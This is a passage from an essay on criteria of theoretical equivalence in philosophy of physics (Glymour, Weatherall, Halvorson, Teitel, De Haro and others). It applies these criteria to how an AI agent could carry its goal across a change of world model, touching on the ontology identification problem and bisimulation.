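Glymour knew about this problem and suggested a looser test for physics. Two theories are equivalent only if we can transform each structure of one into exactly one structure of the other, in both directions. Weatherall describes how Glymour applied this test to two versions of Newtonian gravity. In the usual version, gravity is a force that makes bodies accelerate. In the other, mass curves spacetime and falling bodies follow the straightest available paths, so there is no gravitational force. Each structure of the usual version corresponds to exactly one curved structure with the same masses and trajectories, but each curved structure corresponds to several structures of the usual version. For example, we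 can add the same pull everywhere and change which motions count as unaccelerated, and every trajectory stays the same. Glymour concluded that the two theories are not equivalent. An agent that wants a weak gravitational force on its satellite would have trouble carrying that goal over to the curved version, since φ would have to map the new model to one of several force fields that fit it equally well.

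Learned world models are further still from first-order logic. With a neural network, someone has to extract a vocabulary from the weights before defining any terms. An agent that writes its world model as a program, like the one that plays the ARC-AGI-3 games, already has names for its object types and rules. It could in principle define each old type in terms of the new ones, but the definitions would be code, so the theorems above would not apply to them directly.

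### Definability in all of mathematics

Meadows tries to keep the idea of translation without first-order logic. He starts from a remark by the philosopher David Wallace, who treats physical theories as collections of mathematical structures and notes that people still need a language to describe those structures. Meadows takes that language to be the whole of mathematics, expressed in set theory. Two theories are then interdefinable if mathematicians can define a way to turn each structure of one into a structure of the other, and then back into the original structure.

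Textbook proofs of equivalence fit this idea well. Mathematicians can describe a topological space by listing its open sets or by listing the neighbourhoods of each point. Each can be defined from the other. A neighbourhood of a point is any set that contains an open set around that point, and an open set is any set that is a neighbourhood of all its points. Translating one description into the other and back returns exactly the original.

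Showing that two theories are *not* interdefinable is much harder. The usual axioms of set theory are compatible with the assumption that some formula arranges all sets in a well-ordered list. On that assumption, we can match the first topological space in the list with the first group (a structure used to describe symmetry), the second with the second, and so on. This makes two very different theories interdefinable, although the matching ignores everything about spaces and groups except their places in the list. So we cannot prove from the usual axioms alone that two theories with equally many structures fail this simple version of the test.

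Even without that assumption, the simple version wrongly counts the theory of collections with one object as interdefinable with the theory of collections with two, because the matching can rely on how the objects are built from other sets. Meadows removes this information by treating the basic objects as atoms with no internal structure, then building a universe of sets on top of each structure. Definitions may use anything in that universe. If a structure consists of two bare atoms, swapping them changes nothing, so no definition can pick out one of them, and the matching that relied on their internal structure no longer works.

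The new framework still accommodates the textbook equivalences, and it can establish some differences that the simple version cannot. Meadows acknowledges that it does not fully avoid the problem of the list, and uses forcing, a technique for constructing alternative universes of sets, to reduce the effect. This problem would matter to an agent. An argument that swaps objects works only if the swap leaves the structure unchanged, and no swap does that in a detailed record of a room where every object has its own position. A translation that worked like the list could match "the room is warm" with an arbitrary collection of new states and still count as a definition in the language of mathematics.

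### What an observer can do

The physicist Max Tegmark makes the choice of criterion depend on an observer's abilities. In *Defining the mathematical family tree with a minimal programming language* (2026), he compares mathematical descriptions that each consist of some objects and some functions on them. He uses four notions of equivalence, each of which counts more descriptions as the same than the one above it in the table.

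| Equivalence | What it takes for two descriptions to be equivalent | An observer who cannot tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | They differ only in the labels on the objects | Cannot see labels |
| Compositional | Chaining the functions of either one produces the functions of the other | Can also feed the result of one measurement into another |
| Computational | The same, with equality tests and if–then choices allowed | Can also compare results and act on the comparison |
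| Definitional | "For all" and "there is" suffice to define the functions of each from those of the other | Can also search through all the objects |

The integers show how the levels differ. Subtraction alone produces zero, as x − x, and addition, as x − ((y − y) − y). So the integers with subtraction are compositionally equivalent to the integers with zero, addition and subtraction. Addition alone cannot produce zero, because adding 5 to itself gives only 10, 15 and so on. But an observer who can search through all the integers can find zero as the one number z for which x + z = x for every x. A goal may not require this search. An agent that wants a counter to read zero only has to recognise zero when it appears, which it can do by testing whether x + x = x.

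For a small set, we can count how many descriptions each notion treats as different. There are 19,683 possible operations that combine any two of three objects into one of the three. Ignoring labels leaves 3,330, and Tegmark computes that compositional equivalence leaves 411. Definitional equivalence leaves 4, because two descriptions of a finite set are definitionally equivalent, apart from labels, exactly when they have the same symmetries, and three objects allow only four patterns of symmetry. An agent with a finite world model can therefore translate any goal that respects the symmetries of the new description. A goal of filling the left cup has no translation if swapping the cups leaves the new description unchanged.

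Tegmark thinks that intelligent observers in the physical universe are roughly at the computational level, with limits on how much they can measure and compute. Observers at the definitional level appear not to exist, because nobody can reach more than a small fraction of the universe. This makes definitional equivalence less useful to an agent. Suppose everyone in an organisation of 10,000 people is ranked in a single order, and the agent wants Ann to be at the top. If its old model records a numbered rank for each person, the agent checks Ann's number. If the new model records only who stands above whom, the translated goal is that Ann stands above everyone else, and the agent has to compare her with 9,999 people. If it can't observe some of them, it may translate its goal correctly and still be unable to find out whether the goal has been achieved.

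## Third view: the same if they have the same structure and symmetries

Definitional equivalence compares theories through their vocabularies, but physicists seldom write down a formal vocabulary. They usually specify a theory by its structures, such as the shapes spacetime can take or the ways a field can vary. A simple test would count two theories as the same if every structure of each is an exact copy of some structure of the other.

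Barrett shows in *Equivalent and Inequivalent Formulations of Classical Mechanics* that this test is too strict. Physicists write general relativity with either of two sign conventions. One makes separations in time positive and separations in space negative, and the other reverses the signs. No structure under one convention is an exact copy of a structure under the other, yet physicists normally treat the choice as a matter of notation. Hans Halvorson made the same point with other examples in 2012. According to Weatherall, Halvorson concluded that a bare collection of structures leaves out how they relate to one another, which is part of the theory, and suggested using categories to record those relations. On the third view, two theories are the same if their categories are equivalent and the matching between them preserves all predictions.

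### Categories and functors

A category consists of objects and arrows. Each arrow runs from one object to another, or from an object back to itself. Arrows that meet end to end combine into a single arrow, and the grouping doesn't matter when three or more combine. Every object has an identity arrow, and combining it with another arrow leaves that arrow unchanged. To turn a theory into a category, we take its structures as the objects, and as the arrows we take the maps between them that preserve whatever we take to be physically significant. Two structures are isomorphic if an arrow leads from one to the other and a second arrow undoes it. A symmetry is an isomorphism from a structure to itself.

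Suppose an agent monitors a circuit with three terminals. Its old model gives each terminal an electric potential in volts, for example (0, 5, 9). Its new model records only the differences, here 5 volts from the first terminal to the second and 4 volts from the second to the third. The potentials (100, 105, 109) give the same differences, as do infinitely many others. For now, let both categories have only identity arrows.

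A functor is a map from one category to another. It takes objects to objects and arrows to arrows, and it respects identities and combinations. Subtracting potentials gives a functor from the agent's old category to its new one. Two categories are equivalent if some functor between them passes three tests:

- *Essentially surjective:* every object in the second category is isomorphic to one that the functor reaches. Subtraction passes, because for any set of differences we can put the first terminal at 0 and work out the others.
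- *Faithful:* the functor never merges two different arrows that run between the same two objects. Subtraction passes, because no two objects here have more than one arrow between them.
- *Full:* for any two objects, every arrow between their images comes from an arrow between the objects themselves. Subtraction fails. The lists (0, 5, 9) and (100, 105, 109) have the same image, which has an identity arrow, but no arrow connects the two lists.

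Suppose we now add an arrow between any two lists that differ by the same number of volts at every terminal. The functor takes each new arrow to an identity arrow, which makes the functor full. It is still faithful, because at most one shift takes one list to another. The two categories are now equivalent, although every structure is unchanged.

When a functor passes all three tests, there is a functor back, and a round trip ends at an object isomorphic to the one it started from. In the circuit, the functor back could always put the first terminal at 0. The list (100, 105, 109) would then return as (0, 5, 9), which is isomorphic to it.

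### Potentials and fields

The circuit is a small case of the example that Weatherall (2014), in *Are Newtonian Gravitation and Geometrized Newtonian Gravitation Theoretically Equivalent?*, uses to argue for the third view. Physicists can describe electromagnetism by the field F alone. They can also describe it by a potential A, which has four components at every point of spacetime, and calculate the field from the way A varies:

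F_ab = ∂_aA_b − ∂_bA_a

Here a and b each stand for one of the four directions in spacetime, and ∂_a is the rate of change in direction a. For any smooth function ψ, replacing A_a with A_a + ∂_aψ changes the field by ∂_a∂_bψ − ∂_b∂_aψ, which is zero because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. Physicists call this replacement a gauge transformation.

Many potentials therefore give the same field, so the two descriptions are different theories by Glymour's one-to-one test. But physicists switch freely between the two descriptions and regard potentials that differ by a gauge transformation as descriptions of the same situation. Glymour's criterion also requires definitions, and nobody has settled what counts as one in electromagnetism.

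Weatherall's solution is to include the gauge transformations among the arrows. An arrow from A to A′ is then a pair of a spacetime symmetry and a gauge transformation that together take A to A′. The functor to the category of fields takes A to its field F, keeps the spacetime symmetry and drops the gauge transformation. It is essentially surjective because every field that obeys Maxwell's equations has a potential. It is faithful because A, A′ and the spacetime symmetry determine the gauge transformation. It is full because, if a spacetime symmetry takes the field of A to the field of A′, we can use the symmetry to carry A′ back to a potential with the same field as A. These two potentials must differ by a gauge transformation, which we can pair with the symmetry to get an arrow from A to A′.

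Without the gauge transformations, the functor is not full and the two categories are not equivalent. Weatherall (2018) notes in *Why Not Categorical Equivalence?* that even with them, the conclusion that the two descriptions are equivalent is provisional. The descriptions make the same predictions about classical charged matter. In the Aharonov–Bohm effect, however, a quantum particle crosses a region where the field is zero but the potential is not, and the potential measurably affects the particle.

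### Which goals carry over

The arrows also determine which goals an agent can translate without making an arbitrary choice. *Definable Categorical Equivalence* (Hudetz, 2018) states the underlying idea that only features the chosen maps leave unchanged count as meaningful. Affine geometry, for example, allows maps that stretch the plane in one direction. These maps keep parallel lines parallel but change distances, so the goal of making two fences parallel makes sense in affine geometry, while the goal of making one fence 100 metres long does not.

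Suppose an agent replaces its old theory with an equivalent one. The functor back from the new theory to the old one can serve as φ, but there are usually many such functors. In electromagnetism, φ has to choose one potential for each field, and any potential with the right field will do. If the old utility function U gives two of these potentials different utilities, then two equally good choices of φ give the same field different utilities. So the translation is free of arbitrary choices only if

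U(X) = U(Y) whenever X and Y are isomorphic.

If U meets this condition, every functor that reverses the original one gives the same pulled-back goal. Translating a structure into the new theory and back also leaves its utility unchanged, because the result is isomorphic to the original.

Gauge transformations do not change the field, so a goal about field strength meets the condition for these transformations. A goal that the potential at some point be zero fails, because one gauge transformation can set the potential there to zero and another can set it to 7. In the circuit, "keep the second terminal 5 volts above the first" carries over, but "keep the second terminal at 5 volts" carries over only if the agent specifies which terminal counts as zero.

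The arrows for electromagnetism also include symmetries of spacetime, which restrict goals about field strength too. Shifting the whole field a metre to the left gives an isomorphic structure, so the agent can't state its goal as a field strength at particular coordinates. It has to identify the place by what is there. For example, a hospital agent can have the goal of a 1.5 tesla field at the centre of a scanner if the structure includes the scanner, because any symmetry that moves the field moves the scanner with it.

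### Gravity with and without a force

Glymour's own example, Newtonian gravity, raises the same issue. Each structure of the curved version corresponds to several structures of the version with a force, which differ from one another by a uniform pull. Weatherall shows that the two versions are equivalent if we treat those several structures as the same, by adding arrows between them, and inequivalent if we treat them as different.

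Physicists have traditionally thought of gravity in the first way. Weatherall leans towards the second, partly because no experiment could distinguish the structures in question. Newton arguably recognised this already, since a corollary in the *Principia* states that bodies move among themselves in the same way if equal accelerations act on all of them in parallel directions. The first way also leads to contradictions in a universe evenly filled with matter. The gravitational force would have no preferred direction, so it should be zero everywhere, but Newton's equation then implies there is no matter.

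Whether we add the arrows determines whether an agent can keep the goal of a weak gravitational force on its satellite. If we add them, two isomorphic structures can assign the satellite different forces, so the goal fails the condition. A goal about the difference in pull between the satellite's two ends passes, because adding the same pull to both leaves the difference unchanged. A goal that the satellite not spin also passes because, as Weatherall notes, rotation is the same in all the isomorphic structures.

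The choice makes no difference in one common situation, where all matter lies within a finite region and gravity fades to zero far away. Adding a uniform pull would break the second assumption, so each curved structure determines the force, and Weatherall finds that all the versions are equivalent. An agent that models the solar system as isolated could therefore keep its original goal.

### Absolute rest

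Newton thought that space itself provides a standard of rest. Leibniz replied that no one could discern a difference between a world in which every body is at rest and one in which they all move together in a straight line at constant speed. Weatherall (2017), in *Classical Spacetime Structure*, reads this as an argument that Newton assumed too much structure. Suppose an agent has the goal of bringing a cargo to absolute rest, then adopts a version of Newtonian physics without absolute space.

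*Categories and the Foundations of Classical Field Theories* (Weatherall 2015) describes this change with a functor. Newtonian spacetime has durations, distances between simultaneous events, a standard of acceleration, and a field η that defines rest. If ξ is a body's velocity through spacetime, its absolute velocity is ξ − η. Galilean spacetime has all of this structure except η. The functor from Newtonian to Galilean spacetime deletes η and is faithful and essentially surjective. It is not full, because Galilean spacetime has extra symmetries called boosts, which add the same constant velocity to everything. Boosts are not symmetries of Newtonian spacetime because they would change what counts as rest.

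A functor that fails only to be full *forgets structure*. Objects with less structure have more symmetries, because their symmetries have less to preserve. Another example, from *On Representational Redundancy, Surplus Structure, and the Hole Argument* (2019), is the functor that takes a plane with two chosen axes to the same plane without them. A functor that fails only to be essentially surjective forgets properties, and one that fails only to be faithful forgets what category theorists call "stuff". *Understanding Gauge* (2015) adds that these comparisons depend on which functor is used. Groups have more structure than sets by one functor, but Weatherall gives another that reverses the comparison.

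To pull back its goal, the agent needs a φ that restores η, but nothing in the new model determines which η to use. Suppose the cargo drifts past a dock at 3 metres per second. If φ uses an η that moves with the cargo, the cargo is already at rest and the agent has nothing to do. If φ uses an η that moves with the dock, the agent has to stop the cargo. The agent could instead make the two categories equivalent by adding boosts to its old one, but its goal would then give isomorphic structures different utilities. A goal that the cargo be at rest relative to the dock carries over either way.

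### Who chooses the arrows

In all of these examples the verdict depends on which maps we include, so the criterion looks circular. Someone who includes the gauge transformations has already decided that the value of a potential means nothing, and the theorem's conclusion only repeats that decision. If we included an isomorphism between every two structures, the only goals left would be those that give everything the same utility.

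Defenders reply that the choice of arrows exposes a hidden disagreement. Barrett applies categorical equivalence to two formulations of classical mechanics. Lagrangian mechanics describes a system by its positions and velocities, and Hamiltonian mechanics by its positions and momenta. Textbooks call them equivalent, but the philosophers Jill North and Erik Curiel argue that they are not. Barrett shows that the textbooks are right on one understanding of the two theories, and North and Curiel are right on some others.

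This reply is reasonable for philosophers who want to identify where two sides disagree. An agent also has to resolve the disagreement, so it needs a reason for its arrows other than wanting the two theories to match. Physicists have such a reason for gauge transformations, because nothing in classical electromagnetism could distinguish the configurations they connect. An agent has no comparable reason to put an arrow between a warm room and a cold one.

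### When the arrows carry too little information

Hudetz raises a different objection, that categorical equivalence ignores what is inside each structure. For example, the category of finite-dimensional vector spaces, with linear maps as arrows, is equivalent to a category whose objects are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, with matrices (tables of numbers) as arrows. Engineers can use the vectors in a three-dimensional space to represent the forces on a bridge, but they can't do this with the number 3.

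The criterion is weakest for theories with few arrows. If every arrow is an isomorphism and no structure has any symmetry except the identity, two theories are equivalent whenever they have the same number of structures, counting isomorphic ones as one. Many world models are like this, because a detailed record of a room usually has no symmetry. Suppose an agent's old model has the states cold, right and hot, its new model also has three states, and both have only identity arrows. All six ways of pairing the states are equivalences of categories, and four of them assign the utility of "right" to a room that is too cold or too hot. The separate requirement to preserve predictions can exclude these four, but the category structure does not help to exclude them.

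One reply is that the arrows of a rich category can encode the internal structure of its objects. In the category of sets, the arrows are functions, and every set has exactly one function to any given one-element set. We can use this property to identify the one-element sets without looking inside them. Each element of a set X then corresponds to an arrow from a one-element set to X. If someone replaced every set with an unlabeled point but kept the arrows, we could still work out how many elements each point stood for.

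Weatherall, who had proposed the criterion for physics, later argued that this reply fails for general relativity. Most of the theory's spacetimes have no symmetries. If the arrows are the isomorphisms, such a spacetime has arrows only to its own copies, so we can swap it with another spacetime without symmetries and leave the pattern of arrows unchanged. Weatherall also gives a deliberately silly pair of theories. *Directions* describes a plane of directions in which north and east are physically special, and *Baubles* describes two shiny things, one red and one blue. Each theory has essentially one structure, with no symmetry except the identity, so their categories are equivalent, even though one structure contains infinitely many directions and the other contains two baubles. Weatherall concludes that categorical equivalence is plausibly necessary for two theories to be the same, but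 not sufficient.

Hudetz's repair, *definable categorical equivalence*, also requires the functors in both directions to come with a manual that defines each structure of one theory from the corresponding structure of the other, using the same definitions every time. Hudetz states this for structures in higher-order logic, which can also refer to sets of objects and to sets of those sets. These structures include stochastic processes, causal graphs and games, all of which can serve as world models. The repair again requires a formal language, and Weatherall doubts that most physical theories have one obvious choice of language. The repair also would not protect the agent with three states, since a manual can define the new "cold" as the old "hot".

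Weatherall describes a more modest use of categories, which he credits to Sarita Rosenstock. Physicists usually already have in mind a relationship between two theories, such as the formula that gives F from A. They can check whether it defines a functor and whether that functor is full, faithful and essentially surjective. If it fails, the kind of failure indicates what has been lost. This seems the right use for an agent too. The tests can reveal a fault in a proposed φ, but the agent has to draw on what it knows about the world to propose one.

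### Structures that the laws rule out

In *On some examples from first-order logic as motivation for categorical equivalence*, March starts from a pair of theories with infinitely many predicates that are categorically equivalent but seem to differ in content. To address this, March adds to each theory's category the structures that contain the right kinds of things but break the theory's laws. March divides a theory's axioms into preconditions, which fix what the theory applies to, and laws, which can be false of those things. Two theories are equivalent in March's sense if their larger categories are equivalent and the equivalence matches lawful structures with lawful ones and unlawful with unlawful.

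This separates Directions from Baubles. March's larger category for Baubles includes structures with any number of shiny things in two colours. Some of these have new symmetries, because swapping two red baubles changes nothing. For Directions, March lets any two perpendicular directions be the special ones, and the structures still have no symmetry except the identity. So the larger categories are not equivalent.

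In electromagnetism, whether the field and potential descriptions are equivalent depends on how we treat a law which implies, among other things, that there are no isolated magnetic poles. Any field calculated from a potential obeys this law automatically. If we treat the law as part of the definition of a field, the two descriptions remain equivalent. If we treat it as a law that might have been false, the field description also includes structures that break the law by having isolated poles, and no potential corresponds to them. In that case, an agent whose goal is to find an isolated magnetic pole could state its goal using fields, although the goal would be impossible to achieve. After switching to potentials, the agent could no longer state it.

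March's criterion can also separate theories that are Morita equivalent. If a rabbit arrives at the animal shelter, it breaks the old model's law that every animal is a cat or a dog, but the old model can still describe it as an animal that is neither. The new model cannot describe it, because it has no general category of animal. An agent that wants every animal fed loses something by switching to the new model, unless the shelter used "animal" to mean just "cat or dog". March regards this dependence on interpretation as an advantage, because we have to decide which axioms are definitions and which are claims about the world. But someone has to make that decision before we can use the criterion to tell whether two models are equivalent.

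## Fourth view: the same if they are about the same things

The philosopher Lawrence Sklar objected in 1982 that Glymour's criterion ignores what a theory's words mean. He compared the theories "All lions have stripes" and "All tigers have stripes". Replacing "lions" with "tigers" turns the first into the second, so the two theories are definitionally equivalent, although tigers have stripes and lions don't. Weatherall gives a more realistic case, following an example by Bas van Fraassen. The same mathematics of random motion describes a grain of pollen in a fluid and the price of a share, so every statement about the grain's position translates into one about the price. After this translation, an agent that wants to keep the grain near the middle of its dish would try to hold a share price steady.

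According to the fourth view, two world models are the same only if they are about the same things and make the same claims about them. De Haro and Cinti (2026), in *Dualities in Physics*, state a condition of this kind for physical theories, and it applies equally well to φ. An interpretation assigns to each state of a model the situation in the world that the state represents. If i₀ is the interpretation of the old model and i₁ that of the new one, the condition is

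i₀(φ(s)) = i₁(s) for every new state s.

So translating a state must not change which situation it represents. Suppose the agent's goal depends only on the situation, so that U(o) = w(i₀(o)), where w gives each situation a value. The pulled-back goal is then U(φ(s)) = w(i₀(φ(s))) = w(i₁(s)), so the agent values each situation as it did before.

A refinement can't meet this condition exactly, because one old state covers several situations that are separate states in the new model. The natural weaker requirement is that i₁(s) be one of the situations φ(s) covers, which is enough to exclude the share price.

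### Interpretation and inference

Kevin Coffey argued in 2014 that for two theories to be equivalent just means that they have the same interpretation. By Weatherall's account, this requires them to represent the same things, with the same structure and the same laws. Whether they do depends on how people interpret the theories, so a formal test cannot settle it. This would explain why philosophers disagree about electromagnetism and Newtonian gravity. People who think potentials are real interpret the same equations differently from people who treat potentials as only a calculating tool.

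Nguyen (2017), in *Scientific Representation and Theoretical Equivalence*, bases a version of this view on how scientists use theories. Two theories are equivalent if their models support the same claims about the same systems. The two sign conventions in general relativity meet this condition. Suppose a clock drifts freely from one event to another, and the squared separation between the events is +25 under one convention and −25 under the other. A physicist who knows which convention is in use concludes in both cases that the clock records 5 seconds.

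Nguyen's version is easier for an agent to apply, because the agent can compare the conclusions it draws from each model without first working out what every term refers to. But some of those conclusions must be about things the agent can't observe. Otherwise Nguyen's version would be the same as the first view.

### What the mathematics leaves out

In *What Theoretical Equivalence Could Not Be*, Teitel (2021) argues that formal criteria have few consequences outside mathematics. People can use almost any symbol or structure to represent almost anything. A community could use English as we do, except that writing a sentence in a certain font negates it. So we can't properly ask whether two pieces of mathematics have the same content until we know how someone is using them.

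Defenders of formal criteria usually reply that they also require the two theories to make the same predictions, which excludes the lions and tigers. Teitel answers with the example of a Newtonian universe that has a true state of rest. One person there claims that its centre of mass is moving at 1 metre per second, and another claims 2 metres per second. The two claims have the same logical form and no observation could distinguish between them, but they can't both be true.

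Teitel thinks defenders who added a further requirement would face a dilemma. If the requirement is close to "the theories have the same content", it makes the formal test redundant. If it is much weaker, defenders need an argument that the requirement and the formal test are together enough, and Teitel finds no such argument in their work.

We could treat two theories as the same if they agree on everything that matters to physics. The usual formulation of general relativity starts from points of spacetime, and another starts from an algebra of functions. Rosenstock, Barrett and Weatherall proved in 2015 that the two formulations have matching categories once we reverse the arrows in one of them. They suggested that this result narrows the gap between believing in spacetime points and doing without them.

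Teitel argues against this candidate by imagining two versions of particle physics. In one, every fundamental particle is conscious, and in the other, none is. Physicists could use either version for all their work, and the two match formally, but they plainly make different claims. The difference could matter a great deal to an agent whose goal is to prevent suffering. Defenders might say that we understand "conscious" independently of physics, whereas "spacetime point" gets its meaning from the mathematics. But Teitel points out that Newton and Leibniz were arguing about points of space long before anyone had the mathematics of general relativity.

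These arguments show that a formal match is not enough, but it may still be necessary. Glymour originally proposed definitional equivalence only as a necessary condition.

### Dualities

Physicists call two theories dual if their states and quantities match one to one, and the match preserves the values of the quantities and how the states change over time. In *Theoretical Equivalence and Duality*, De Haro (2019) bases an account of equivalence on this kind of match and on constraints on interpretation. The constraints are needed because dual theories can look very different and need not describe the same situation.

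The Ising model, for example, represents a magnet as a grid of tiny arrows that point up or down. A duality discovered by Hendrik Kramers and Gregory Wannier in 1941 matches the grid at high temperatures with the grid at low temperatures. An agent that used this duality as φ to carry over the goal of keeping a magnet cold would heat the magnet instead. De Haro and Cinti regard these duals as inequivalent under the usual interpretation, because one describes a hot grid and the other a cold one. By contrast, physicists can write quantum mechanics in terms of positions or momenta, and they normally treat the two versions as one theory.

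String theory provides a harder case. It describes particles as tiny vibrating strings and requires more dimensions of space than we see. Suppose one extra dimension is a circle of radius R. A string can move around the circle, with a momentum that comes in whole-number steps n, and it can also wrap around the circle m times. In units where the string's characteristic length is 1, its mass M satisfies

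M² = n²/R² + m²R² + a term for the string's vibrations.

Swapping n with m and R with 1/R leaves the mass unchanged. If R = 10, n = 3 and m = 1, the first two terms are 0.09 and 100. If R = 0.1, n = 1 and m = 3, they are 100 and 0.09. All the other quantities match too, and physicists call this equivalence T-duality.

If an agent wants the circle to have a radius of at least 10, what happens to its goal depends on which of two readings is correct.

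On the first reading, the theories describe one world twice, and only what they have in common represents anything. Dean Rickles defends a similar view. The radius is then a feature of the description, like the choice of which terminal in a circuit counts as zero volts. A goal that gives radius 10 and radius 0.1 different utilities gives one situation two utilities. But the agent could keep a goal about the circle's measured size. A thought experiment by Robert Brandenberger and Cumrun Vafa suggests that any measurement would find a large circle, whichever radius the theory uses. If the designers wanted a large circle for something they could do with it, this goal may be all they need.

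On the second reading, which Jeremy Butterfield supports, R and 1/R refer to different radii, so the theories contradict each other. The agent has achieved its goal according to one theory and failed according to the other. It must not use the duality as φ, because that would turn "at least 10" into "at most 0.1". It should translate "radius" as "radius", but then it has to decide between two theories that no measurement can distinguish.

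De Haro and Cinti don't think either reading holds for every duality. They count duals as equivalent only if the theories match formally and a single interpretation of the shared part fits the systems that both theories describe. Finding such an interpretation can take work, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee that one exists.

### Different lists of what exists

A goal can also seem to lose its object because the new theory doesn't mention it. LeBrun (2025), in *Equivalent Theories and Ontological Commitment*, sets out three claims that cannot all be true:

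- Equivalent theories require the same things to exist.
- A theory requires exactly those kinds of things to exist that its "there is" sentences mention.
- Some equivalent theories have "there is" sentences about different kinds of things.

LeBrun's main example is a pair of theories about the geometry of spacetime, one that mentions only points and one that mentions only lines. They are Morita equivalent, since two points determine a line and two crossing lines determine a point. If they are also physically equivalent, as LeBrun thinks plausible, they illustrate the third claim. LeBrun also keeps the first claim but rejects the second, which many philosophers take from Quine. It is then harder to work out what has to exist for a theory to be true than to work out what the theory mentions.

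There are two other responses. Barrett and Halvorson hold that the two theories are about the same things and merely use different languages. LeBrun objects that philosophers could then no longer get rid of dubious objects by rewording, as when someone who doubts that holes exist calls a cheese "perforated" instead of saying it has holes. Jill North allows that one of the theories may give a more direct picture of reality even if both carry the same information. LeBrun replies that anyone who says this is claiming to know more than physicists, who have no evidence in favour of either theory.

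The objection about rewording has little force when we apply it to goals. An agent that wants a cheese without holes shouldn't accept one with holes just because its new model calls them perforations. Similarly, an agent with a goal about points that adopts the theory of lines can translate its goal, as long as the goal specifies a kind of thing. The smallest plane that obeys the usual axioms about parallel lines has four points and six lines. A goal that there be at least five *lines* is met in both theories, but a goal that there be at least five *things* is met only in the theory of lines, because in the theory of points only the four points count as things.

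LeBrun also gives an example for readers who think Morita equivalence is too loose. One theory of an electrical network assigns potentials to its terminals, and the other assigns field values to its wires. LeBrun expects these theories to be definitionally equivalent, but that seems wrong because a network can have more wires than terminals, and explicit definitions don't add objects.

### Finding the diamonds

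In AI alignment, the fourth view appears as the ontology identification problem. The diamond-making agent that could consider only universes of classical atoms is an example. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes how such an agent might represent its goal. In its model, each carbon atom is a 6 followed by a list of the atoms it bonds with. The utility function counts the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s.

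Then the agent learns nuclear physics, and its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no 6s. Intuitively, it should now count nuclei with six protons, because the 6s represented those nuclei all along. The article calls this step utility rebinding and gives no formula for it, but considers several partial solutions.

The designers could replace atoms with quantum fields as the basic things in every hypothesis. But physicists have known about quantum fields for only about a century, and if they discover something more basic, the agent will have the same problem again. Alternatively, the designers could let the agent use any program that predicts its inputs, and write a routine to find diamonds inside that program. In an extreme case, the program might simulate a universe whose inhabitants work out the predictions. The routine would have to decode that universe, find the inhabitants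 and search their minds for a concept of diamond.

A compromise is to restrict the agent to hypotheses in a language people can read. The article's example is dynamic Bayesian networks, which represent how variables affect one another from one moment to the next. The hope is that the simplest successful network will contain a recognisable category for diamond. But that network might only simulate another program that simulates the environment, and then people again couldn't find the diamonds in it.

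Even in a readable model, the agent needs a way to recognise diamonds. The designers could supply a description, such as a cluster of six particles of one kind, six of another and six of a third, with bonds to four similar clusters. The agent could search its model for whatever fits the description, and search again whenever the model changed. This works only if the designers can guess how future models will represent carbon, and it may settle doubtful cases by accident. Carbon-14 has eight neutrons, so this description excludes it whether or not the designers wanted that.

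The designers could instead show the agent labelled pictures and define diamond as whatever caused them. But every picture has other causes, such as the camera. Arbital also describes a stranger failure, which it credits to Paul Christiano. An advanced agent might conclude that a distant superintelligence is probably simulating it. The most probable cause of the pictures would then be whatever that superintelligence chose.

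When a search gives several answers, the article recommends that the agent ask its programmers. But the agent first has to find the programmers in the new model, and "programmer" may have lost its meaning along with "diamond".

These difficulties can arise without a revolution in physics. A realistic agent would use a model with several levels, reasoning about wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. It would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new particles.

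A commenter on the article argues that the problem is an artefact of the example, because nobody would build a useful agent by writing out a definition of diamond. The agent would learn the word from experience, and could relearn what it refers to by the same process after adopting a new physics. This is a good reason not to write definitions by hand, but the learning process still has to attach the word to diamond itself rather than to its appearance, or pictures of diamonds will satisfy the agent's goal. The commenter agrees that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem.

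### Comparing interpretations

Defenders of formal criteria object to this whole approach on the grounds that nobody can directly check that a state of a model corresponds to a situation in the world. To specify i₀ and i₁, someone has to describe the situations, in English or in more mathematics. As Weatherall notes, people can express the same interpretation in different ways, so we need to know when two interpretations are the same. Suppose a 6 is defined in the old model's manual as "an atom of the element in soot and diamond", and a certain cluster is defined in the new model's manual as "a nucleus with six protons, and its electrons". The agent is back to its original question of whether these are the same thing.

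In *Interpretation and equivalence; or, equivalence and interpretation*, Dewar (2017) criticises the assumption that interpreting a theory is like interpreting foreign literature. For Dewar, interpreting a theory mainly means working out how the meanings within it fit together. This makes formal relations part of interpretation, but it helps less with the pollen and the share price, where the internal relations are the same.

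Teitel replies that physicists already understand some concepts before they write any equations. Textbooks explain that a symbol represents mass density, and readers know roughly what that means. Everyone has to explain how such concepts get their content, and the problem must have a solution, since physics works. This is a fair answer for people, but an agent may have no concepts outside the model it is replacing, in which case its designers' explanations are just more inputs for it to interpret.

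Several philosophers therefore combine the two approaches. Hudetz adds conditions about interpretation to a formal criterion. *A Middle Way on Theoretical Equivalence* treats the right kind of formal match as necessary for equivalence. It also argues that some formalisms suit a given reality better than others, even though anyone can stipulate that a formalism represents anything.

An agent can combine them too, by using samples. While it still has both models, it can describe a particular diamond ring with each and require φ to match the two descriptions. A few samples would exclude the share price and the reversed temperatures. From these samples alone, the agent would not know how to treat a kind of thing that none of them contained, such as a diamond made of carbon-14.

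## Fifth view: the same if their states respond alike to actions

On the fifth view, two world models are the same if an agent can match their states so that matched states look the same and, whatever the agent does, lead to matched states again. The agent can then plan in either model and expect the same results. While it still has both models, it can look for such a match by comparing how they describe a diamond ring and what they predict will happen if it drops the ring, heats it or scratches glass with it.

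Computer scientists call such a matching a bisimulation. Robin Milner and David Park introduced the idea around 1980 to compare programs that run side by side. Larsen and Skou adapted it to probabilistic systems in 1991, and Givan, Dean and Greig later adapted it to Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′|s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a numerical reward R(s, a) for taking that action in that state. The agent's utility is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less.

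Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004, online 2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, restate the definition that Givan, Dean and Greig use. A bisimulation sorts the states into classes so that any two states s and t in the same class meet two conditions for every action a:

- R(s, a) = R(t, a)
- P(C|s, a) = P(C|t, a) for every class C, where P(C|s, a) is the total probability of moving to a state in C

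If the model has observations, these must match too. To compare two models, we pool all their states and sort them into classes. The models are bisimilar if every state in each model shares a class with some state in the other.

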